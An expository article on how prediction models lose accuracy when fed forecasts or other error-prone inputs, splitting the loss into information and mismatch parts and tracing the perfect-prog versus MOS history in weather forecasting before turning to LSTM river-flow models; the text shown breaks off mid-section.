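# How learned models cope with errors in their inputs, including forecasts and other model-made estimates

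## Why a wrong input costs more than the information it lacks

A learned model is a rule that a computer fits to past examples, each pairing inputs with an outcome. These examples usually contain accurate records, but in use the model often receives less accurate inputs, such as a forecast, an estimate from another model, or its own earlier output. Input error is the difference between the value the model receives and the true value. It makes predictions worse in two ways, and more training can reduce only one of them.

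For example, a gas supplier fits a model to years of measured temperatures and household gas consumption. To predict tomorrow's consumption, the model needs tomorrow's temperature, so the supplier uses the weather forecast in place of a measurement. Small temperature errors matter. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) reports that, for electricity, a 1 °C error can throw a demand forecast off by hundreds of megawatts.

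*Forecasting residential gas demand* (Fabbiani, Marziali and De Nicolao, 2019) measured the effect for Italy. It trained five kinds of model on data from 2007 onward and tested them on the years 2015 to 2017, once with the true temperature of the coming day and once with the day-ahead forecast. The best model, a small neural network, had a root-mean-square error of 3.65 million cubic metres a day with true temperatures and 4.04 million with forecasts. The mean squared error rose from 13.3 to 16.3, so errors in the temperature forecasts account for about 18% of the squared error when forecasts are used.

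In both runs the models trained on the same kind of temperature that they later received, so the 18% comes only from knowing less about tomorrow's temperature. A supplier that trains on measured temperatures and then switches to forecasts can lose further accuracy, because the model still weights temperature as if it were exact. Published accuracy figures often leave out both losses. Most of the papers covered by the *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) tested their models on the weather that occurred, and the review warns that their reported accuracy is probably too optimistic.

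### Where inputs come from

An observed input is an instrument reading. Its error is often small enough to ignore, though a single blood pressure reading can be well above or below the patient's usual level. A reanalysed input comes from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. Reanalyses fill in places and hours that had no instrument, which makes them convenient training data, but they exist only for the past. A forecast input is a value issued in advance, and its error generally grows with lead time, the time between issuing the forecast and the moment it describes.

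Other inputs describe the present but come from another model. A self-driving car has only a detector's estimate of where a pedestrian stands. Epidemiologists who study air pollution seldom have a monitor at every subject's home, so they predict the exposure there with one model and use the prediction as an input to another. *Measurement error in two-stage analyses, with application to air pollution epidemiology* (2012) points out that the errors in such estimates differ in size from subject to subject and are correlated, so the estimates for two subjects can be wrong together.

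A self-generated input is the model's own earlier output. A weather simulator that advances six hours at a time uses its prediction for noon to predict the weather at 6 p.m., and a language model continues from words it has just produced.

A clean-trained model has learned from observed or otherwise accurate inputs. Matched training means training a model on inputs, such as archived forecasts, that have the same kind of error as the inputs it will receive in use.

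### Information loss and mismatch loss

Here x is the true input, w is the available input, y is the outcome and f is the model trained on clean inputs. If quality is measured by mean squared error, the best possible prediction from w is E[y|w], the average outcome over all occasions when the available input had that value.

The clean-trained model's miss on any one occasion is the gap between the outcome and this average, plus the gap between the average and f(w). Among occasions with the same w, the outcome's gap averages to zero and the model's gap stays constant. Their product therefore averages to zero too, and when one squares the sum only the squares remain:

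expected error = E[Var(y|w)] + E[(E[y|w] − f(w))²]

The term E[Var(y|w)] is the mean squared error of the best prediction from w, and no model that has only w can have a lower error. The information loss is this term minus the error with true inputs. The term E[(E[y|w] − f(w))²] is the mismatch loss. It measures how far the clean-trained model's predictions are from the best ones given w, and it disappears if retraining brings the model to E[y|w].

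This split holds for any model and any kind of error. Information loss can even be negative, if w contains information about the outcome that x lacks. Statisticians usually rule this out by assuming that the error is non-differential, which *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2018) defines as w and y being independent once x is known. Forecasts need not satisfy this assumption. The load-forecasting review describes a model of ten buildings' electricity use that made smaller errors at longer horizons with predicted temperatures than with actual ones. That may be an accident of one dataset, but it is mathematically possible.

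### A worked example

Let y = 2x + noise, where x and the noise are independent, normally distributed and have mean 0 and variance 1. The available input is w = x + u, where u is an error with variance 1, independent of both. A model trained on plenty of accurate data learns to predict 2x.

With true inputs, the model's predictions are off only by the noise, so its error is 1. With w, it predicts 2x + 2u. The extra 2u adds 4 to the error, because doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, so the error rises to 1 + 4 = 5. Ignoring the input and always predicting the average of y would do equally well, since the variance of y is also 5.

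Half of the variance of w comes from x and half from error, so the best estimate of x is w/2, and a model retrained on w learns to predict y as w, with a slope of 1 instead of 2. Its mean squared error is 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, where 4 is the square of the original slope, 0.5 is the remaining variance of x, and 1 is the variance of the original noise. Retraining therefore recovers two of the four units that the clean-trained model lost. Those two were mismatch loss, and the other two were information loss.

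| Prediction | Input received | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained, slope 2 | true x | 1 |
| Clean-trained, slope 2 | noisy w | 5 |
| Retrained, slope 1 | noisy w | 3 |
| Retrained, slope 1 | true x | 2 |
| Clean-trained, slope 2 | corrected w/2 | 3 |
| Always the average | none | 5 |

The retrained model does worse on accurate inputs, with an error of 2 compared with 1 for the model trained on clean inputs. Matched training fits a model to one quality of input, so a later improvement in that input creates a new mismatch. The best slope also depends on the size of the input error. It would be 1.6 with an error variance of 0.25 and 0.4 with a variance of 4, so a model that receives both one-day and ten-day forecasts needs some indication of which it is receiving to use either well.

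For any slope β, input variance S and error variance N, the information loss is β²SN/(S + N) and the mismatch loss is β²N²/(S + N). They add up to β²N, and the mismatch loss is N/S times the information loss. Retraining can therefore recover little when the forecast is accurate. For example, if the error variance is a hundredth of the input variance, the mismatch loss is a hundredth of the information loss.

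Fabbiani and colleagues arrived at the same product β²N for Italian gas. Below 18 °C, which covers 63% of days, demand rises by 10.56 million cubic metres for each degree of cooling. The variance of their temperature errors was 0.063 square degrees, so the added squared error should be 0.63 × 10.56² × 0.063, or about 4.4. With that included, the predicted typical error is about 4.2 million cubic metres, close to the 4.04 they measured. The formula strictly gives the loss of a model trained on clean inputs, though they present it as the limit for the best possible forecaster. The two nearly coincide here because the temperature errors, about a quarter of a degree, are small even compared with ordinary day-to-day changes.

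Systematic errors behave differently. Suppose that w is always exactly one unit too high. The clean-trained model then misses by 2 every time on top of the noise, so its error is again 1 + 4 = 5. But no information is lost, and a retrained model removes all of the extra error by subtracting the offset.

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) made a similar comparison for medicine in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They simulated models that turn a measurement such as body weight into a patient's probability of disease. They fitted each model to 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on 2,000 more, with different amounts of random error in the measurement, and repeated every scenario 10,000 times. One of their performance measures, the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none),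 so the same decomposition applies.

Averaged over noise levels, single-input models fitted to the more precise measurements scored 0.204 on those measurements and 0.257 on noisier ones (lower is better). Models fitted to the noisier measurements scored 0.230 on them. The total rise of 0.053 was therefore split almost evenly between information loss (0.026) and mismatch loss (0.027). Models fitted to noisy data and then given precise data scored 0.220, which is better than their 0.230 on noisy data but worse than the 0.204 of models fitted to precise data.

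Models moved to noisier measurements than they were trained on gave probabilities too close to 0 and 1, while models moved to more precise ones gave probabilities too close to the average. Performance carried over when the measurements had the same error in both places, however poor they were. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) draws a similar lesson for intensive care, that a model that works on new patients may not work when they are measured differently, and that a test at another hospital should look at both.

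### Why noisy inputs flatten slopes

Statisticians call the fall in the slope from 2 to 1 attenuation, or regression dilution. Random error spreads out the inputs without increasing their covariance with the outcome, so the fitted line flattens. *Reflection on modern methods* explains that, in the simple linear case, the error multiplies the slope by var(x)/(var(x) + var(u)), which is one half in the worked example.

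More data does not remove the bias that a noisy input causes in an estimated slope. Arslan (2026), in *Berkson Error*, simulated 3,000 cases with a noisy input and a true slope of 0.8, and estimated a slope of 0.55. In 1,000 repetitions, none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true slope.

Whether the flattened slope is a fault depends on what it is used for. Suppose x is a patient's long-run blood pressure and w is a single reading at a clinic. If future patients will also have a single reading of the same quality, the flattened slope gives the right prediction for them, and correcting it to its full size would recreate the mismatch. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (2024) notes that the statistical literature has largely avoided prediction from inputs with errors, and that work described as prediction sometimes assumes the inputs will be error-free when the model is used,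 even though the training data contained errors.

Predicting the effect of an intervention requires the true slope. A drug that lowers a patient's real blood pressure changes x, not just the reading. In the worked example, lowering x by one unit lowers y by 2, but someone who took the retrained model's slope as causal would expect y to fall by only 1. The best available predictor can therefore mislead someone who uses it to choose an intervention.

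When inputs are correlated, part of a noisy input's effect is attributed to the other inputs that move with it, so errors don't simply shrink every slope. This is useful for prediction, because a demand model trained on the same kind of unreliable temperature forecasts it will receive in use can put less weight on them and more on yesterday's demand. The same weights would be wrong as a description of what drives demand.

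### Correcting the input instead of the model

In the worked example, correcting the input has the same effect as retraining the model. If we halve w and give z = w/2 to the clean-trained model, it predicts 2z = w. The retrained model makes the same prediction, so both have an error of 3.

Halving works because it changes the type of error. The original w has classical error: it equals the truth plus an error that is independent of the truth. The halved value is a calibrated forecast, meaning that across all the cases where it takes a given value, the truth averages that value. The truth equals the forecast plus an error that is independent of the forecast. This is called Berkson error, after the statistician Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. In his example, a laboratory worker pipettes a set volume into test tubes. The recorded volume is the intended one, and the actual volumes scatter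 around it.

A forecast error that is independent of the forecast must depend on the true value. *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001) shows that when recorded values are optimal predictions, their errors are correlated with the true values. For example, forecasts for very hot days tend to be too cool. For the same reason, calibrated values vary less than the true values. In a diet study that Freedman uses as an illustration, an equation that predicts people's log potassium intake from a questionnaire, age and sex captures only about a quarter of the real variation, so a table of predicted intakes contains far too few extreme values.

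When Arslan replaced the noisy input with a predicted one, however, the estimated slope was 0.79, close to the true value of 0.8. Epidemiologists use this property in regression calibration, which replaces each error-prone input with the best estimate of its true value before fitting the model. Forecasters do something similar. For example, the entry described in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (2021) used a linear model to predict the error of the supplied weather forecasts, then passed the corrected forecasts to the demand model.

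The correction must use all the inputs together. Arslan simulated two correlated inputs with true slopes of 0.6 and 0.4. Predicting each input from its own noisy measurement gave average slopes of 0.67 and 0.53, both too large, while predicting each from both measurements gave 0.60 and 0.40. An input corrected separately is calibrated on its own, but the other measurement still contains information about the input's remaining error, and in the regression that information ends up in the wrong slope.

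When the response is curved, correcting the input is no longer equivalent to retraining the model. Let y = x², with no other noise, and give the clean-trained model the calibrated forecast z. The truth varies around z with variance 0.5, which raises the average of x² to z² + 0.5. The model predicts z², so whatever the forecast, it is too low on average by 0.5, the forecast's error variance. Its mean squared error is 1.75, of which 1.5 is information loss and 0.25 is mismatch loss. Correcting the input is still far better than using the raw w, which would give the clean-trained model an error of 7, but only retraining reduces the error to 1.5.

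Gas demand has a bend of this kind at 18 °C, where heating stops. When the forecast is exactly 18 °C, a model trained on error-free temperatures predicts no heating, although the temperature will fall below 18 °C on about half of such days. If the forecast errors are normally distributed with a typical size of a quarter of a degree, the model would underpredict demand on these days by about a million cubic metres on average, based on the Italian figures. The bias is practically zero one degree away from the bend.

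Running the model trained on clean inputs on many plausible values of x and averaging the outputs can also remove this bias, without retraining. For y = x², this restores the missing 0.5. This method requires a forecast with a trustworthy spread, such as an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The few low-voltage studies in the load-forecasting review that used weather predictions used single values.

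### When the output becomes the next input

A rollout is a long prediction made by repeatedly feeding a one-step model its own output, so each mistake becomes part of the next input. This differs from a demand model that uses a weather forecast, because the demand model's mistakes do not alter the forecast. The growth of error in a rollout is called compounding error. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) prove a limit on it in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

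Let ε be the largest error that the model makes in one step from an exact starting point, and let L be the largest factor by which the model can stretch a difference between two inputs. After one step the error is at most ε. In the next step the model stretches it to at most Lε and adds a fresh error of up to ε. The step after that brings the total to at most L²ε + Lε + ε. After H steps:

e_H ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

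For L = 1 the bound is Hε. With a one-step error of ε = 0.01 and a rollout of H = 50 steps, that gives 0.5. With L = 0.9 the bound is about 0.10 and would hardly rise however long the rollout, because old errors fade as fast as new ones arrive. With L = 1.1 it is 11.6, more than a thousand times the one-step error.

The bound describes the worst case. A deterministic linear model can reach it, but for most other models L is the steepest slope anywhere, and the error in a typical rollout stays below the bound. A bound of 11.6 also guarantees nothing about a quantity that only varies between −1 and 1.

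Asadi and colleagues show that L can be the stretch factor of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller. Their proof treats the two cases separately, and each depends on the model's accuracy at different states. Using the model's factor requires accuracy at states that the real system visits, which is where training data come from. If L is the real system's factor, the model must instead be accurate at states it has produced itself, which may be unlike anything in a clean-trained model's data. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that ε holds everywhere. In practice developers measure ε on recorded data, and a low value there limits the rollout's error only if the model's own stretch factor is small.

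Some of the growth is information loss, which no training can prevent. If the real system multiplies differences by 1.1 at every step, an error of 0.01 in the starting state grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps, even if the model is perfect. The model's own errors can in principle be removed, but matched training is harder to arrange than it was for gas demand. Retraining a demand model doesn't change the weather forecasts it receives, whereas retraining a model that runs on its own output changes that output and therefore the errors it has to cope with. This is one reason developers often use noise injection, which adds artificial random error to the inputs during training.

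## Weather statistics: training on observations or on forecasts

American forecasters faced the choice between clean and matched training in the 1940s, before computers predicted the weather. Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau first drew a map of the expected high-altitude airflow over the coming days, then used it to judge the weather on the ground. William Klein, who worked on the Bureau's extended forecasts, looked for a statistical rule for the second step. In 1948 he related five-day winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley to maps of the pressure pattern about three kilometres up, averaged over the same five days.

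Klein tested the rule on new data, as Glahn recounts in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, a history of statistical forecasting at the Bureau. With observed maps, the rule identified the correct class of rainfall relative to normal about two-thirds of the time and clearly beat the official forecaster. With maps forecasters had drawn in advance, it was correct only about one-fourth of the time, worse than the official forecaster.

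Klein may have been too pessimistic in concluding that his method would have to wait for much better forecast maps. He used the same rule on observed and forecast maps, so the fall from two-thirds to one-fourth combines information loss with mismatch loss, and his figures don't show how much each contributed. A rule fitted to the forecast maps might have recovered part of the difference.

### Perfect prog

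Klein's method became known as perfect prog, short for perfect prognosis, because it treats the forecast as if it were perfect. The first step fits an equation to past observations:

y(T) = a + b·x_obs(T) + error

Here y(T) is the local weather at time T, such as a station's maximum temperature, and x_obs(T) is an observed upper-air quantity at the same time. The second step puts a forecast of that quantity into the equation:

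ŷ(T) = a + b·x_fc(T)

Real equations have several predictors but work the same way. The numbers a and b come from clean data, and they stay the same whether the forecast is for one day ahead or five.

In September 1968 the Bureau began sending its forecasters temperature forecasts from perfect prog equations for 131 cities, 24 to 60 hours ahead. The equations' inputs included an upper-air forecast and the previous temperature at the station. For the later periods that temperature had not yet been observed, so the computer used the one it had just predicted. The system's input errors could therefore come from both the upper-air forecast and its own earlier output.

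### Model output statistics

By the mid-1960s, computer models of the atmosphere produced the upper-air forecasts. Glahn, then a meteorologist at the Bureau, saw that relations fitted to observations worked less well when he applied them to the forecasts, though the results were still useful. He thought it obvious that the equations should relate surface weather to the forecasts themselves. This required a long run of forecasts from one model, but the models were changing rapidly and senior managers had no interest in collecting such an archive. Glahn and his colleague Dale Lowry therefore adapted two existing models into a small one of their own, partly to build up the forecast history they needed.

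The method they developed is model output statistics, or MOS. For each lead time h, it fits an equation to archived forecasts:

y(T) = a_h + b_h·x_fc,h(T) + error

Here x_fc,h(T) is the value the model predicted for time T, h hours beforehand. In use, the same equation is applied to a new forecast with the same lead time. In an early description, quoted by Dallavalle in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, Glahn and Lowry wrote that the method "builds in the biases and inaccuracies of the numerical model".

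The first MOS product, in June 1968, fell well short of this design. It predicted surface wind at 105 stations in the eastern United States from a constant and the two components of the wind implied by the forecast pressure pattern. The developers had only a few months of data, so they pooled all the stations into one sample. They also fitted the equations at a single hour of the day and used them for every lead time.

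Later equations had more terms. A program first picked the predictor that explained the most variance in the outcome, then the one that most increased the explained variance, and so on until further predictors added too little. The candidates included recent observations and the time of year as well as model output. NOAA's *What is MOS?* still lists model forecasts, earlier observations, and local geography and climate as the inputs.

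*How to Use the NGM MOS Guidance Effectively* (Maglaras, 1993) works through one such equation, which calculates the probability of rain in a 12-hour period of the cool season from a constant and 11 predictors. Most of the predictors are numbers between 0 and 1 that indicate how far the area around a station exceeds some threshold, such as a forecast of at least 0.01 inches of rain. In a borderline case, with all of those set to 0.5, the terms add up to a 62% chance of rain. Two forecasts of rainfall amount contribute 35 of the 62 points.

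### How weights change with lead time

A MOS slope shrinks as the forecasts used to fit it become less accurate. For a single predictor, least squares gives b_h = cov(x_fc,h, y)/var(x_fc,h), where x_fc,h is the forecast at lead time h and y is the observed weather. An atmospheric model produces storms and heatwaves at any lead time, so the variance of its forecasts stays roughly constant. But a ten-day forecast often puts a storm in the wrong place, which lowers its covariance with the observed weather and therefore the slope.

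The earlier example, y = 2x + noise, shows how this affects accuracy. Suppose the forecast has the same variance as the truth, 1, and correlation r with it, and its errors are non-differential. Perfect prog keeps the slope of 2 and has a mean squared error of 1 + 8(1 − r). MOS uses a slope of 2r and has a mean squared error of 1 + 4(1 − r²). The difference, 4(1 − r)², is the mismatch loss.

| Correlation of forecast with truth | Perfect prog slope | MOS slope | Perfect prog error | MOS error |
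|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.76 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.56 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 4.64 |
| 0.0 | 2 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 5.00 |

At short lead times, the two methods hardly differ. As the correlation falls, the error of MOS approaches 5, the error from always predicting the average. The error of perfect prog exceeds 5 once the correlation drops below one half, so ignoring the forecast and predicting the average would then be more accurate.

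*Postprocessing of Numerical Model Output to Obtain Station Weather Forecasts* (Kalnay, 2003) describes the same limits for real forecasts. At long range, the error variance of MOS approaches the natural variance of the weather. The error variance of the raw model output approaches twice that amount plus the square of the model's bias. The doubling occurs because the forecast and the weather vary independently at that range, and both variations count as error.

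*Common Verification Methods* reports a Canadian case in which perfect prog predicted the wind at an ocean buoy on 575 occasions in 1985 and 1986. The correlation between the forecast and observed wind was 0.789 at zero hours and 0.595 at 36 hours. According to the same paper, the line that best predicts the observations from the forecasts becomes flatter as forecast quality declines, and a horizontal line means no skill. MOS builds this flattening into its equations.

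MOS forecasts lose sharpness, the tendency to depart from the average. In the table, the typical size of a MOS departure equals its slope, so at a correlation of 0.3 the forecasts vary less than a third as much as those of perfect prog. A user who wants the smallest squared error should accept this, but one who needs gale warnings may not, because a long-range MOS equation will almost never predict a gale. According to Glahn (2022), in *50 Years of Model Interpretation at the Meteorological Development Laboratory*, the National Weather Service, as the Bureau became, used wind equations that minimised squared error but then inflated the predicted speeds to increase the number of strong winds forecast.

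### The two methods compared

Matched training had no clear advantage at first. Glahn and Lowry published the method in December 1972, and Dallavalle summarises their tests. The MOS equations proved useful for wind when compared with forecasters' own aviation forecasts. For the day's maximum temperature, in tests between 1969 and 1971, MOS was about as accurate as Klein's perfect prog and less accurate than the official forecasts. The MOS temperature forecasts also had a leftover bias, which Glahn and Lowry suspected was partly caused by changes to the atmospheric model during the period of their archive. They suspected the same of a bias in their snow probabilities.

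By August 1973 MOS had nonetheless replaced perfect prog for most temperature forecasts up to 60 hours ahead, and the scores for maximum temperature clearly improved. Perfect prog returned in 1987 as a stopgap. The Weather Service had introduced a new atmospheric model, the Nested Grid Model (NGM), two years earlier and did not yet have enough NGM forecasts to fit MOS equations. It therefore issued perfect prog forecasts from the NGM for about 200 stations, alongside the existing MOS forecasts from an older model, the LFM.

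Forecasters could now compare MOS and perfect prog forecasts every day. *A Comparative Verification Study of MOS and NGM-Perfect Prog* (1987) compared their forecasts of rain probability and temperature for southern New England in the first warm season. Northrop (1988), in *MOS vs. NGM-Perfect Prog Guidance Winter 1987-1988*, compared them at three places in Oregon from October to March. MOS had the better (lower) Brier score for rain in 19 of 24 comparisons. Its advantage was greater in the later forecast periods, where it did better in 11 of 12 comparisons in the last two periods, up from 8 of 12 in the first two. For the midnight UTC run at Portland, for example, MOS scored 12.68 and perfect prog 13.01 in the first period, and they scored 15.06 and 19.42 in the fourth.

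Temperature errors followed the same pattern. Neither method was better at 12 hours, but MOS was considerably more accurate from 24 to 48 hours, as expected from the shrinking slopes. Northrop attributes most of perfect prog's poor rain scores to probabilities that were too high, especially at longer lead times, where the MOS probabilities moved towards the climatological average. However, the winter was unusually dry, which favours any method that avoids high probabilities, and the two sets of forecasts came from different atmospheric models.

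The National Weather Service's *NGM MOS Guidance Update* (1989) reports a cleaner test, in which both methods were applied to the NGM. Developers fitted MOS equations to only ten months of warm-season forecasts and tested them on two other months, August 1987 and April 1988. MOS was more accurate than the equations fitted to observations for maximum and minimum temperature at 119 stations and for cloud cover at 204. Because both methods used the same model, a better atmospheric forecast can't explain the result.

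### Thirty per cent or seventy at Albany

The two methods could give very different forecasts for the same day. In one case for Albany, New York, the NGM and the LFM predicted very similar humidity and rainfall, and both predictions were accurate. Yet perfect prog, applied to the NGM's output, gave a 30% chance of rain, while MOS, applied to the LFM's output, gave 70%.

*A Case Study of Perfect Prog vs MOS POP Forecasts* (1989) traces the gap to the predictors in the equations. It attributes the low figure to how developers had constructed the perfect prog equations, which could make rain probabilities far too low under certain conditions. The forecast error that day was small, so bad input does not explain the gap.

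Kalnay notes that developers who fit perfect prog equations to station observations can't use the same variable as both predictor and outcome. Observed rainfall, for example, can't help to predict whether it rained, because it already contains the answer. A MOS equation can use the model's rainfall forecast, which supplied more than half of the probability in Maglaras's example. If the perfect prog equation for Albany didn't use forecast rainfall, or gave it little weight, a confident and correct forecast of rain would have raised the equation's probability of rain too little. This may explain what happened at Albany, but it's uncertain.

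The Albany figure was too low, while most of the Oregon figures were too high. A forecaster therefore can't correct perfect prog's probabilities by always moving them in the same direction. The correction depends on the equation, the atmospheric model and the lead time, and MOS estimates it from the archive.

### What an unchanged archive costs

MOS needs several years of archived forecasts from the same model that will produce the future ones. Kalnay points out that these conditions discourage improvements to the model. Every upgrade changes the forecast errors, which brings back some of the mismatch that MOS had removed.

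In April 1985 the Weather Service replaced the perfect prog equations it used for forecasts several days ahead with simple MOS equations. It had fitted these to output from its global model, but then applied them to a newer version of that model. The MOS temperature forecasts never became as accurate as the perfect prog ones had been. In their history of these forecasts, Erickson and Carroll, two of the Weather Service's developers, give the change of model as a possible reason.

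Perfect prog equations remain valid when the forecast model changes, because they describe how the real atmosphere relates to local weather. A better model therefore improves their forecasts immediately. The equations also work where no archive of model forecasts exists. In 1984 the Weather Service still used perfect prog for temperatures 72 hours ahead, because its archive of LFM forecasts did not extend that far.

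The length of the record matters most for rare events. If heavy snow falls on one day in a hundred, two six-month seasons contain about four cases, and fifty such seasons contain about ninety. MOS developers often got more cases by fitting one equation to all the stations in a region, but such an equation ignores local effects, such as those of a lake or a mountain slope, unless they are common to the whole region.

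Long records also help when an equation has many coefficients. Kalnay puts the usual number of predictors at 10 to 20. If each day were independent, estimating 16 coefficients from two six-month seasons would add about 4% to the equation's squared error, compared with less than 0.2% for fifty seasons. Weather persists from day to day, so the real figures are higher. Still, an increase of a few per cent matters little when the mismatch is large. In the table above, at a correlation of 0.6, perfect prog's error is 18% higher than that of MOS. At 0.9 the difference is only about 2%, and a longer record could outweigh it.

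### Combining long records with matched data

One compromise is to give MOS a perfect prog forecast as a predictor. Vislocky and Young (1989), in *The use of perfect prog forecasts to improve model output statistics forecasts*, tried this for rain at four stations in Pennsylvania. They built three perfect prog models, combined each with MOS, and tested the combinations on six months of forecasts. All three combinations improved slightly on MOS alone, but the probability that chance had produced the improvement ranged from 6% to 33%. Either the long record used to train the perfect prog models added little to MOS, or six months of forecasts were too few to show the benefit.

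The Weather Service tried a calibrated form of perfect prog for its longer-range forecasts in 1992, because the model kept changing. The calibrated form outperformed both the original perfect prog and the simple MOS of 1985. New MOS equations then outperformed it, and MOS has produced all of these forecasts since January 1995.

Kalnay proposed a method with two equations, linked by a reanalysis. The first predicts the reanalysed value from the forecast, which removes the forecast model's bias and gives poor forecasts less weight. The second predicts the local weather from the reanalysed value. Only the first equation needs archived forecasts, and it should need few coefficients. Developers can fit the second to decades of reanalysis and keep it when the forecast model changes. In effect, the method corrects the input before giving it to a model trained on clean inputs.

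Marzban, Kalnay and Sandgathe, in *More on MOS, Perfect Prog, and More*, compare this method, which they call RAN, with the other two for the linear case. Perfect prog has a bias equal to its slope times the model's average error. MOS and RAN have none, because their intercepts absorb it. The comparison of error variances is equally simple. If b is the slope fitted to observations, b_h the MOS slope, and both equations use a predictor valid at the same time, their result is equivalent to:

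V_PP − V_MOS = var(x_fc)·(b − b_h)²

In the original linear example, where the input has variance 2 and the slopes are 2 and 1, this gives a difference of 2, the same mismatch loss as before. The difference can't be negative, so given enough data, perfect prog can at best equal MOS.

The same formula holds for RAN, with the product of its two slopes in place of b. In the linear example that product is 1, the same as the MOS slope, so RAN predicts as accurately as MOS. But this depends on the errors being non-differential, and a real forecast may contain extra information about the outcome. For example, a model's temperature forecast may reflect cloud that the reanalysed temperature doesn't capture. RAN discards that information, which MOS keeps.

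RAN has less of what Marzban and colleagues call uncertainty, the scatter in a forecast that comes from estimating the coefficients on a limited sample. When the predictor is one standard deviation from its average, their formulas give an uncertainty of about 0.2% of the outcome's variance for RAN and 0.5% for MOS, assuming two six-month seasons of archived forecasts, fifty seasons of reanalysis and correlations of 0.8 in both steps. The difference is tiny with one predictor, but it matters more with many predictors, short archives or frequent model changes.

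Another solution is adaptive regression, which updates the equation's coefficients after every new observation and gives recent cases more weight, so it can follow a change of model within days. Kalnay reports a test on 24-hour temperature forecasts at eight US stations in July and August 1997. The raw model had a typical error of 5.36 K. Adaptive regression with a single predictor reduced this to 3.07 K, and MOS, with more than ten predictors and several years of training, reduced it to 2.29 K. In squared error, adaptive regression removed about two-thirds of the raw model's error and MOS about four-fifths. A short, recent record can therefore give much of the improvement that MOS does, provided that the errors are mostly systematic.

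### Rerunning the past

Reforecasts avoid much of the conflict between having a long archive and having one that matches the current model. Developers run the current model on old dates, starting from the conditions of the time, and fit MOS equations to the results, so they don't have to wait for an archive to build up. According to Glahn, the Weather Service first reran an operational model for this purpose in the NGM project of 1988. Between August and December, a supercomputer recreated a year of forecasts, starting from October 1986. This gave the developers a second warm season of data, which made the 1989 comparison possible. They considered two seasons close to the minimum for reliable equations.

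Limited computing power restricts how closely reforecasts can match the operational model. In the late 1990s, Erickson and Carroll had two and a half years of forecasts from the then-current global model and added reruns for every fifth day from January 1992 to March 1997. The reruns added about a year of data but came from a coarser version of the model. A later set of reforecasts covered 25 years, also at reduced resolution. Calibrating with it gave far better rain probabilities than the raw forecasts did, so reforecasts that match the operational model imperfectly can still be useful when the record is long.

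AI weather models, which learn from past reanalyses, can produce reruns with much less computing than physical models. A physical model forecasts a day in 1995 about as well as a similar day now, but an AI model trained on data from 1995 may forecast that year better than any new one. MOS equations fitted to such reruns would give the forecasts too much weight, a milder form of the problem with perfect prog. Developers can avoid this by using only years that the AI model was not trained on, but that leaves them with a short record again.

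## River forecasts: models trained on past weather and run on predicted weather

A river's flow depends on rain that fell hours or weeks earlier and snow that fell months earlier. A river model therefore takes in a long record of weather, and any day of that record can contain errors. Hydrologists usually fit these models to reanalyses or station records and then run them on weather forecasts, which is the same approach as perfect prog. Many of these models are now neural networks, and two studies from 2026 measured how they cope with the switch to forecasts.

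### How a network turns weather into flow

Most of these networks are LSTMs, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM processes the weather one day at a time and carries a list of numbers, its cell state c, from each day to the next. On day t it computes:

c_t = f_t·c_{t−1} + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

The top line updates the memory. The forget gate f_t, a number between 0 and 1 for each cell, sets how much of yesterday's value to keep, and the input gate i_t sets how much of the new content g_t to add. The bottom line gives the day's output h_t, scaled by the output gate o_t, and a final layer converts h_t into river flow.

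The network computes every gate from the day's weather x_t and the previous output h_{t−1}. For example, the forget gate is f_t = σ(W·x_t + U·h_{t−1} + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W, U and b. A cell that tracks snow can then hold its value through a frost and release it in a thaw.

If the forget gate stays at 0.99, a cell still holds about 40% of what entered it 90 days earlier. At 0.7, only 8% remains after a week. Errors in the weather inputs fade at roughly the same rates, so a cell that tracks snow can carry a winter's errors into spring. Constant errors build up the most. In a cell that adds up 90 days of snowfall, independent daily errors of about 1 mm produce a total error of about 9 mm, while a constant excess of 1 mm a day produces an error of 90 mm.

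One network usually covers hundreds or thousands of basins, each the area that drains past a river gauge. The network also receives fixed facts about each basin, such as its slope, soil and forest cover.

### Two measures of skill

The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant prediction, the river's average flow:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − average)²

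NSE is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the flow. A perfect model scores 1, always predicting the mean flow scores 0, and there is no lower limit. Within one basin, a fall in NSE therefore splits into information loss and mismatch loss, just as a rise in mean squared error does.

The Kling–Gupta efficiency, or KGE, combines three properties of the prediction:

KGE = 1 − √((r − 1)² + (β − 1)² + (γ − 1)²)

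Here r is the correlation between predicted and observed flow, β is the ratio of their averages, and γ is the ratio of their relative variabilities (standard deviation divided by average). A perfect model again scores 1, but the constant prediction scores about −0.41.

Matched training can improve one score and worsen the other. A model with a correlation of r = 0.6 and the right average and variability has a KGE of 0.60 and an NSE of 0.20. Shrinking its predictions' departures from the average to 60% of their size, which minimizes the squared error, raises the NSE to 0.36 but lowers the KGE to 0.43.

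### Replacing a year of reanalysis with forecasts

In *BiasCast*, Konold, Feigl and colleagues (2026) predicted the next day's peak flow at 451 gauges in Central Europe, in basins with little human influence. Their LSTMs received 365 days of weather. They trained the models on data from 2003 to 2009, tuned them on 2010 to 2013 and tested them on 2014 to 2017.

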